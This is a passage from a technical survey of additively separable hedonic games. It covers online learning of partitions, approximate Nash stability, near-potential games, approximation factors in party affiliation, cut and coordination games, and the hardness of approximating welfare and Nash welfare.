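Cohen and Agmon also give a bound, larger by a factor of about $n^{3/2}$, for agents who observe only their total utility, but its proof has a gap. The proof relies on separate estimates of each coalition's utilities and assumes that the estimated game has an exact potential, which does not follow from symmetry. If the game had one, the sum of each newcomer's estimated utility on joining a coalition would not depend on the order of arrival. Suppose three agents all value one another at 0, but the observed utilities of agents 1 and 2 as a pair happen to average 0.3, and all other averages are 0. The sum is then 0.3 if the agents arrive in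 the order 1, 2, 3, but 0 if they arrive in the order 1, 3, 2.

Cohen and Agmon's *Decentralized Online Learning by Selfish Agents in Coalition Formation* (2025) avoids this step. Each agent sees only its companions and the total value it gets from them, and shares nothing with other agents. It uses linear regression to estimate how much it values each companion, then gradually shifts its probabilities of choosing each room towards the one that looks best. The paper reports Nash regret that is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

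Agents can have low Nash regret without having found a nearly stable partition. If they all choose rooms uniformly at random in every round, their expected Nash regret is zero, although they learn nothing. In the algorithm with shared data, the agents stop randomizing after the first round, so the regret measures how far their partitions are from Nash stability. In the decentralized algorithm, they continue to randomize, so their partitions can be unstable even when the regret is low.

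*Online Learning of Partitions in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, by Cohen and Agmon, considers an organizer who cares about welfare instead of stability. In each round, an adversary chooses which agents are present and how they value one another, and the organizer must choose a partition before seeing these values, with limits on the number and size of coalitions. Under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a total loss within a constant factor of the best fixed partition's loss, even allowing for an extra loss that becomes negligible per round. If agents can divide their time among several coalitions, an efficient algorithm achieves the best possible regret, both against the best fixed partition and against the best partition in each round.

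## Approximate stability and approximate welfare

In Cohen and Agmon's work, agents form partitions that are only nearly Nash-stable. Agents in real groups may also forgo a small gain from moving, for instance because moving takes effort. A definition of approximate stability can limit this gain in absolute terms or as a proportion of the agent's current utility.

A partition $\pi$ is ε-Nash-stable if no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by moving alone. It is approximately Nash-stable with factor $\rho \geq 1$ if no agent can multiply its utility by more than $\rho$. For every agent $i$ and every $C \in \pi \cup \{\emptyset\}$, the two conditions are

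$$u_i(C \cup \{i\}) \leq u_i(\pi(i)) + \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad u_i(C \cup \{i\}) \leq \rho\, u_i(\pi(i)).$$

Either condition becomes ordinary Nash stability if $\varepsilon = 0$ or $\rho = 1$.

The five-agent circle with values of 18 and 17 between neighbours has no Nash-stable partition, but $\{1,2\},\{3,4\},\{5\}$ is close to stable. Only agent 4 can gain by moving, and leaving agent 3 for agent 5 raises its utility from 17 to 18. The partition is therefore ε-Nash-stable for $\varepsilon = 1$ and approximately stable with a factor of 18/17, or about 1.06.

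In the run-and-chase game, no partition satisfies the condition with $\rho$, however large the factor. Suppose the chaser values the runner at 1 and the runner values the chaser at −1. When they are apart, the chaser has 0 and could have 1, which is more than any multiple of 0. When they are together, the runner has −1 and could have 0. Since an agent can always be alone, the condition with $\rho$ fails whenever any agent's utility is negative. It also fails whenever an agent with utility 0 could gain by moving. But with $\varepsilon = 1$, both partitions of the run-and-chase game are acceptable.

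### Additive slack

Multiplying all values by 1,000 also multiplies all gains by 1,000, so $\varepsilon$ means little until one fixes the scale. If all values lie between −1 and 1, the partition in which everyone is alone is always ε-Nash-stable for $\varepsilon = 1$, because an agent can only join one other agent, who is worth at most 1 to it. This holds with or without symmetry, so only an $\varepsilon$ below 1 is of interest on this scale.

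If every value is 1 or −1, all utilities are integers, so any agent that gains by moving gains at least 1. For $\varepsilon < 1$, the ε-Nash-stable partitions are therefore exactly the Nash-stable ones. Deciding whether one exists remains NP-complete for $\varepsilon = 0.99$ and becomes trivial at $\varepsilon = 1$.

In symmetric games, a little slack removes the difficulty of finding a stable partition. The potential $\Phi$ adds up $n(n-1)/2$ values between −1 and 1, so it can rise by at most $n(n-1)$ in total. If agents move only when they gain more than $\varepsilon$, each move raises $\Phi$ by more than $\varepsilon$, and they stop after fewer than

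$$\frac{n(n-1)}{\varepsilon}$$

moves. For 100 agents and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit is 99,000 moves. The game with 166 agents and a sequence of 21 billion moves has a limit of about 2.7 million once its values are rescaled and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01.

However, the slack can be large relative to some agents' values. In Gairing and Savani's hardness proof, two supernodes assign each other such a large negative value that rescaling makes all other values tiny. In the example with agents $x$, $y$ and $z$, this value is −22. After division by 22, the most that any of the three agents could gain by changing sides is 5/22, or about 0.23. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, all eight ways to divide the three agents between the supernodes are therefore ε-Nash-stable, although only two are Nash-stable, so an ε-Nash-stable partition is easy to find without solving the original problem.

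### Games that are almost symmetric

Additive slack also gives a guarantee for games where the agents in each pair value each other almost equally. Suppose each value $v_i(j)$ differs from the pair's average by at most $\delta$. Replacing both values with their average gives a symmetric game, which has a Nash-stable partition $\pi$.

Now let agent $i$ consider moving from its coalition $A$ in $\pi$ to another coalition $B$. In the averaged game it would not gain. Its real gain differs from its gain in the averaged game by at most $\delta$ for each companion it leaves and each one it joins. There are $|A| - 1 + |B|$ of these, which is at most $n - 1$, so

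$$\text{real gain of } i \;\leq\; \delta\,(|A| - 1 + |B|) \;\leq\; \delta\,(n-1).$$

Like the limit on the number of moves, this bound follows directly from the definitions. In the five-agent circle, $\delta$ is 0.5. When agent 4 leaves agent 3 for agent 5, only two companions matter, so the sharper form of the bound is 1, exactly agent 4's gain.

The bound is useful only if $\delta$ or the coalitions are very small. With 100 agents and $\delta = 0.001$, no agent can gain more than 0.099. With $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is 0.99, which is hardly better than the guarantee from leaving every agent alone. In the undesired guest game, which is far from symmetric, averaging does worse than leaving every agent alone. The partition $\{1,2\},\{3\}$ is stable in the averaged game, but agent 3 can gain 3 by moving in the original game. When all three agents are alone, none can gain more than 2.

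The same calculation applies to noisy estimates. Suppose the true values are symmetric and an organizer's averaged estimates are all within $\delta$ of them. Then, in any partition that is Nash-stable under the estimates, no agent can gain more than $\delta(n-1)$ in true value by changing coalitions.

Agents can also reach such a partition without anyone computing averages. If each agent moves only when its actual gain exceeds $\delta(n-1) + \varepsilon$, each move raises the potential of the averaged game by more than $\varepsilon$, so the earlier limit on the number of moves still applies.

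Rokade, Jain and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem of this kind in *Asymmetric Network Games*, for games in which each player chooses a number from an interval, such as an amount of effort. They use an $\alpha$-potential function, whose change differs from the mover's gain by at most $\alpha$. The averaged $\Phi$ is such a function with $\alpha = \delta(n-1)$. If players make best replies only when they gain more than $\alpha + \varepsilon$, they stop after finitely many moves, at a point where nobody can gain more than $\alpha + \varepsilon$. For a class of games with quadratic utilities, Rokade and colleagues show that $\alpha$ is proportional to the asymmetry of the network. In their example of four friends who almost reciprocate one another's friendship, $\alpha$ is 0.33, a tenth of the highest possible utility.

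*An α-potential game framework for N-player dynamic games* (2024) points out that an α-potential function also turns the search for an approximate equilibrium into an optimization problem. No move can raise the function at its maximum, so no player there can gain more than $\alpha$ by moving. In a hedonic game, replacing the values that two agents assign each other with their average leaves welfare unchanged, and welfare is twice the $\Phi$ computed from these averages. A partition with the highest welfare therefore maximizes $\Phi$, so in an almost symmetric game no agent can gain more than $\delta(n-1)$ by moving.

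### Agents who act on every gain

These results require agents to ignore small gains. In *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011) study what happens when agents act on small gains too. They measure the distance $d$ between two games as the largest difference between a player's gain from a move in one game and its gain from the same move in the other. For any finite game, one can find the closest potential game by solving a convex optimization problem. Efficient methods exist for such problems, but the size of this one grows with the number of strategy combinations, which is huge in the room game. A variant also chooses a scale for each player's utility, which helps if the game is close to symmetric only after rescaling.

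Suppose players move in random order, and each move benefits the player who makes it. In a game at distance $d$ from a potential game, they eventually reach a set of states in which no player can gain more than $d h$, where $h$ is the number of strategy combinations. They may keep moving forever within this set.

The proof concerns moves that players can repeat forever. Any such move is part of a cycle of at most $h$ moves, each of which improves the mover's payoff in the actual game. In the potential game, the gains and losses around the cycle add up to zero. Each move's gain in the actual game is at most $d$ larger than in the potential game, so the actual gains add up to at most $dh$. Since every actual gain is positive, no single gain can exceed $dh$.

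In the five-agent circle, the endless cycle from $\{1,2\},\{3,4\},\{5\}$ has five moves with a gain of 1 each. The distance to the averaged game is 1, which limits the total gain from five moves to 5, and the cycle reaches this limit. Every partition in the cycle is ε-Nash-stable for $\varepsilon = 1$, so no agent can ever gain more than 1 by moving. The general bound is much weaker. Five agents can choose rooms in $5^5 = 3{,}125$ ways, so it only limits an agent's gain to 3,125.

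Closeness to a potential game is essential here. Candogan and colleagues give a two-player game in which changing one payoff from slightly above zero to slightly below zero creates a cycle, and one move in that cycle raises the moving player's payoff by 2. A hedonic game can behave the same way. Suppose the chaser values the runner at 1 and the runner values the chaser at −0.01. The pair is ε-Nash-stable for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. But if the runner leaves to gain 0.01, the chaser can then gain 1 by following, so the agents keep returning to a partition that is far from stable. If the runner ignored gains of 0.01, they would stay together.

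### Approximation by a factor

Multiplicative approximation treats agents with small values the same as agents with large ones. Its best-known results concern party affiliation games, in which agents with symmetric relationships choose between two sides. *Approximating Pure Nash Equilibrium in Cut, Party Affiliation, and Satisfiability Games* (Bhalgat, Chakraborty and Khanna, 2010) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a $(3 + \varepsilon)$-approximate equilibrium for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$.

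In the party affiliation model, every relationship is either friendly or hostile and has a non-negative weight. An agent's payoff is the total weight of its friends on its own side and its enemies on the other side. In the hedonic version, the payoff is the weight of the friends on the agent's own side minus the weight of the enemies there. With two sides, the two payoffs differ by a constant for each agent, the total weight of its enemies, so the games have the same exact equilibria but not the same approximate ones. For example, if an agent is with a friend worth 4 and an enemy worth 3, and a friend worth 2 is on the other side, switching sides raises its hedonic payoff from 1 to 2, a factor of 2. The same move raises its party affiliation payoff from 4 to 5, a factor of 1.25.

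The algorithm relies on non-negative payoffs and a limit of two sides. If $w$ is the total weight of an agent's relationships and $c$ is its current payoff, the agent would get $w - c$ by switching sides. It can therefore always get at least $w/2$ on one of the sides.

Bhalgat and colleagues first sort the agents into layers by total weight, so that weights within a layer do not differ too much. They then move some agents down one layer, until every agent has at least half of its weight in relationships with agents in its own layer or higher ones. The algorithm processes the layers from the top down. Agents in the current layer switch sides as long as this raises their payoff by a factor of more than $1 + \varepsilon$, counting only relationships within the layer and with higher layers. When no agent in the layer can gain that much by switching, the algorithm fixes their choices and goes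 on to the next layer.

An agent that has stopped gets about half of the weight it counted, which is at least about a quarter of its total weight $w$. Agents in lower layers may later choose the sides that are worst for it, but this cannot reduce the payoff it already has. By switching, it could get at most about three quarters of $w$, which is three times as much.

If all agents can switch from the start, without layers, convergence can take exponentially long even when they ignore small percentage gains. For every $k \geq 10$ and every $\varepsilon < 1/(2k)$, Bhalgat and colleagues construct a game with $4k + 2$ agents and a starting state from which every sequence of moves that raise the mover's payoff by a factor of at least $1 + \varepsilon$ has exponential length. *Short sequences of improvement moves lead to approximate equilibria* (Caragiannis, Fanelli and Gravin, 2014) gives an algorithm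 that avoids this problem by coordinating the moves. From any starting state, it finds a polynomially long sequence of improving moves that ends in an approximate equilibrium.

For cut games, in which all relationships are hostile, the best factor remained 3 until *Computing better approximate pure Nash equilibria in cut games via semidefinite programming* (Caragiannis and Jiang, 2022) lowered it to 2.7371. The paper's algorithm sometimes switches a whole group of agents at once. To look for a group whose joint switch would raise the potential considerably, it uses semidefinite programming, an optimization method that represents each agent's side by a vector.

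Caragiannis and Jiang warn that making the potential almost as high as possible does not guarantee an approximate equilibrium. Suppose two enemies have a relationship of weight 1,000 and two others have one of weight 1. Separating only the first pair gives 99.9% of the highest potential, but each player in the second pair has a payoff of 0 and could have 1.

### Factors in symmetric hedonic games

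Giannakopoulos and colleagues note that reversing the signs of all values turns a symmetric hedonic game with $n$ agents into the problem of cutting a network into up to $n$ parts. However, algorithms for cut games are of little use for hedonic games because they need non-negative weights. These correspond to hedonic games with no positive values, where the trivial solution is to leave every agent alone.

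Finding an approximately stable partition in general symmetric hedonic games is PLS-hard for every finite factor $\rho$, so it is as hard as finding a Nash-stable one. This follows from the construction that Gairing and Savani used for their sum rule. In it, agents who dislike one another by whole-number amounts divide between two mutually hostile supernodes. Each agent values each supernode at half the sum of its dislikes, plus 1/4.

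In any approximately stable partition of this game, no agent has negative utility, so the supernodes are in different coalitions. An agent with neither supernode would have a utility of at most 0. But at least one supernode's coalition contains at most half of the agent's dislikes, by value, and joining it would give the agent at least 1/4. So every agent is with a supernode. An agent's utility is non-negative only if at most half of its dislikes, by value, are on its own side, so no agent has a reason to switch sides. The partition is therefore an exact equilibrium of the original game, whatever $\rho$ is.

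In the example with $x$, $y$ and $z$, agent $y$ has utility −0.25 on the wrong side, and no multiplicative factor makes that acceptable. Additive slack, by contrast, allows these small differences, because the supernodes' dislike for each other sets the scale and the differences fall below $\varepsilon$.

### Factors without symmetry

Anshelevich and Sekar (2018), in *Approximate Equilibrium and Incentivizing Social Coordination*, obtain finite factors for asymmetric games in which no agent dislikes another. Each agent chooses from a fixed list of $m$ strategies, such as competing technologies. An agent gets a non-negative payoff for the strategy itself, which may differ between agents, and a non-negative amount for each other agent who chooses the same one. Two agents can benefit unequally from choosing the same strategy.

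With two strategies, an exact equilibrium always exists. Agents first move from strategy 1 to strategy 2 as long as anyone gains, and then from 2 to 1. After the first stage, nobody on strategy 1 wants to leave it. During the second stage, agents only join strategy 1, which makes it more attractive to everyone on it. This stage ends when nobody wants to leave strategy 2 either.

With three strategies, an equilibrium may not exist. In an example with three agents in a circle, each agent gets $\sqrt{2}$ for choosing its own favourite strategy, 1 for choosing the next agent's favourite, and 1 more for choosing the same strategy as the next agent. If each agent chooses its favourite, any of them could increase its payoff from $\sqrt{2}$ to 2 by switching to the next agent's strategy, a gain by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. In every other state, some agent can also gain by at least this factor. Anshelevich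 and Sekar prove that with three strategies, there is always a state in which no agent can gain by more than a factor of $\sqrt{2}$.

A factor of 1.618 is enough for any number of strategies. All agents start with the same strategy, and each may leave it once, for its best alternative, if this raises its payoff by a factor of at least $\rho$. When an agent moves and gets payoff $u$, every other strategy is worth at most $u$ to it, and the starting strategy at most $u/\rho$. Later arrivals at another strategy can only come from the starting strategy, so they add at most $u/\rho$ to its value for the agent. The agent can therefore never get more than $(1 + 1/\rho)\,u$ by moving again. Agents who never moved cannot gain by a factor of more than $\rho$. The two limits are equal when $\rho = 1 + 1/\rho$, which gives the golden ratio, 1.618.

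An organizer can turn such an outcome into an exact equilibrium by paying each agent to stay, with a payment of $\rho - 1$ times its utility, here 62%. Accepting a larger factor can allow higher welfare. If neither agent in any pair benefits more than twice as much as the other, Anshelevich and Sekar guarantee about 29% of the highest possible welfare with a factor of 1.618 and 40% with a factor of 2, for any number of strategies.

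Their proof fails if agents can dislike one another, because a newcomer could then lower the payoff of an agent that has already used its only move. In *Digraph k-Coloring Games*, D'Ascenzo, D'Emidio and colleagues (2024) study asymmetric games of avoidance, in which each agent has a list of others it wants to avoid and gets 1 for each of them in a different group. Payoffs are never negative, but with only two groups, no finite approximation factor guarantees that a stable outcome exists. For example, if three agents in a circle each want to avoid the next one, some agent must share a group with the one it wants to avoid, so it gets 0 and could get 1 by switching. With a third group, all three agents could be separated.

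For any $\varepsilon > 0$, D’Ascenzo and colleagues find a $(1 + \varepsilon)$-approximate equilibrium in polynomial time if the number of groups is at least proportional to $(\log n)/\varepsilon$. In their experiments, agents who took turns making best replies usually reached an exact equilibrium, even though deciding whether one exists is NP-complete for any fixed number of groups greater than one.

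All the factors in this table apply to games with non-negative payoffs:

| Game | Relationships | Number of groups | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party affiliation (Bhalgat and colleagues) | symmetric | 2 | $3 + \varepsilon$ |
| Cut games (Caragiannis and Jiang) | symmetric | 2 | 2.7371 |
| Coordination (Anshelevich and Sekar) | can be asymmetric | 2 | 1 |
| | | 3 | 1.414 |
| | | any fixed number | 1.618 |
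| Avoidance (D’Ascenzo and colleagues) | can be asymmetric | 2 | no finite factor |
| | | about $(\log n)/\varepsilon$ | $1 + \varepsilon$ |

### Approximating the highest welfare

In a symmetric hedonic game, the best Nash-stable partition has the highest welfare of all partitions. An organizer who cannot compute it might accept a partition with, say, half of that welfare, but finding even this is hard in general. *Welfare Approximation in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (Bullinger, Chatziafratis and Shahkar, 2025) proves that approximating the highest welfare within a factor of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ is NP-hard for every $\varepsilon > 0$. For 1,000 agents and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this factor is about 500. Earlier work had proved hardness for the same factor in games where an enemy counts as $-n$. The new proof uses only the symmetric values 1, 0 and $-v$, for any fixed $v \geq 1$.

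The proof uses the problem of finding a large clique, a group of people in a network who are all connected to one another. The game has an agent for each person and one extra agent $z$. Each person and $z$ value each other at 1. Two people value each other at 0 if they are connected and at $-v$ if they are not. If $z$ forms a coalition with a clique, welfare is twice the size of the clique.

Conversely, any partition can be turned into a clique that is at least as good. As long as two people in the coalition of $z$ are not connected, one of them can leave and form a coalition alone. This loses the pair value of 1 with $z$ but removes at least one pair value of $-v$, so welfare does not fall. The people who remain with $z$ form a clique, and breaking up the other coalitions cannot lower welfare. A good approximation of welfare would therefore give an equally good approximation of the largest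 clique, which is known to be NP-hard to find.

A factor of $n$ is easy to achieve, so the hardness result leaves little room for improvement. Pairing up agents to maximize the total value of the pairs achieves this factor and takes polynomial time. In the best partition, we can divide the pairs of agents who share a coalition into at most $n$ rounds, as in a round-robin tournament, so that no agent appears twice in a round. Some round then has at least $1/n$ of the total value, and the best pairing is worth at least as much as that round.

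The hardness result still holds for asymmetric games in which every value is 1 or −1, because replacing each pair of zeros with 1 in one direction and −1 in the other does not change the welfare of any partition. For symmetric games with these values, maximizing welfare is NP-hard, but Bullinger and colleagues leave open whether it can be approximated within a constant factor.

### When the values add up to at least zero

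Welfare can be approximated much better when the sum of all agents' values for one another is at least zero. For this case, Bullinger and colleagues give a randomized polynomial-time algorithm whose expected welfare is within a factor of $O(\log n)$ of the maximum.

They use a related objective from clustering, which rewards putting friends together and also rewards keeping enemies apart. Let $W$ be a partition's welfare, let $A$ be the sum of all values between agents in different coalitions, and let $V = W + A$ be the sum of all values. The clustering objective is $(W - A)/2$, which equals

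$$W - \frac{V}{2}.$$

Since $V$ is the same for every partition, the same partitions maximize welfare and the clustering objective. But a partition that approximates one maximum well may approximate the other poorly. Suppose agents 1 and 2 value each other at 1, agents 1 and 3 value each other at −3, and agents 2 and 3 are indifferent to each other. Then $V$ is −4. If everyone is alone, the clustering objective is 2, half of its maximum of 4, only because agents 1 and 3 are apart. But welfare is 0, while the partition $\{1,2\},\{3\}$ has a welfare of 2.

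If $V$ is at least zero, welfare equals the clustering objective plus a fixed non-negative amount. Adding this amount to both the approximate and the best score cannot worsen their ratio, so an approximation guarantee for the clustering objective also holds for welfare.

Moses Charikar and Anthony Wirth had already found an $O(\log n)$ approximation for the clustering objective with two groups. When $V \geq 0$, two groups can achieve at least half of the highest welfare $W$. Suppose a fair coin toss assigns each coalition of the best partition to one of two groups. Agents in the same coalition stay together, and those in different coalitions end up together with probability $1/2$. If $A$ is the total value between agents in different coalitions, so that $V = W + A$, the expected welfare is $W + A/2 = (W + V)/2$, which is at least $W/2$.

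In a symmetric game, the agents can start from the partition this algorithm produces and make only moves that gain them more than $\varepsilon$. If values lie between −1 and 1, they stop after fewer than $n(n-1)/\varepsilon$ moves, and every move raises welfare. The final partition is ε-Nash-stable, and its expected welfare is still within a factor of $O(\log n)$ of the maximum.

Typical games can also be easier than the worst ones when dislike is strong. Bullinger and colleagues consider random symmetric games in which each pair are either friends, who value each other at 1, or enemies, who value each other at $-n$. If each pair has the same fixed probability of being enemies, forming groups of mutual friends one after another gives a constant fraction of the highest welfare. This works because the largest group of mutual friends has only about $\log n$ members, and the groups the method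 finds are smaller by only a constant factor.

### Approximating Nash welfare

In *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, Marta Pagano and Alexander Schlenga define Nash welfare as the geometric mean of the agents' utilities. They consider only partitions in which no agent has negative utility. In a symmetric game, any partition with positive Nash welfare is contractually Nash-stable. So if the maximum Nash welfare is positive, any partition that approximates it within a finite factor is also contractually Nash-stable.

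The proof uses only the fact that whenever one agent likes another, the other likes it too, so the guarantee extends to asymmetric games with this property. In symmetric games, if agents can veto departures from their coalition, they reach contractual Nash stability within $2n$ moves anyway. Positive Nash welfare also means that every agent is better off than it would be alone.

Approximation ratios for Nash welfare also do not depend on the units in which agents measure utility. If one agent multiplies all its values by 10, the Nash welfare of every partition rises by the same factor. Under ordinary welfare, that agent's interests would count ten times as much.

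Pagano and Schlenga give a simple algorithm for games in which a friend is worth 1 and an enemy $-n$. One enemy outweighs any number of friends, so every coalition must consist of mutual friends. Any group of two or more mutual friends can be split into pairs and triples, so positive Nash welfare is possible exactly when all the agents can be partitioned into pairs and triples of mutual friends. A known matching algorithm finds such a partition in polynomial time. Each agent then has a utility of at least 1 and can get at most $n - 1$ in any partition, so the partition found is within a factor of $n - 1$ of the best.

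If a friend is worth $n$ and an enemy −1, Nash welfare can be positive unless some agent has no friends. For symmetric games of this kind, Pagano and Schlenga approximate Nash welfare within a factor of $2n$. They also prove that approximating it within any factor smaller than 1.0000759 is NP-hard in additively separable games in general, which leaves a wide gap between the factors known to be achievable and those known to be hard.

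Limiting the number of coalitions can make Nash welfare hard to approximate. When an enemy is worth $-n$ and at most three coalitions may form, deciding whether any partition has positive Nash welfare is NP-complete. An algorithm that approximated maximum Nash welfare within any finite factor would decide this, so no such algorithm runs in polynomial time unless P equals NP. With at most two coalitions, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the exact maximum.
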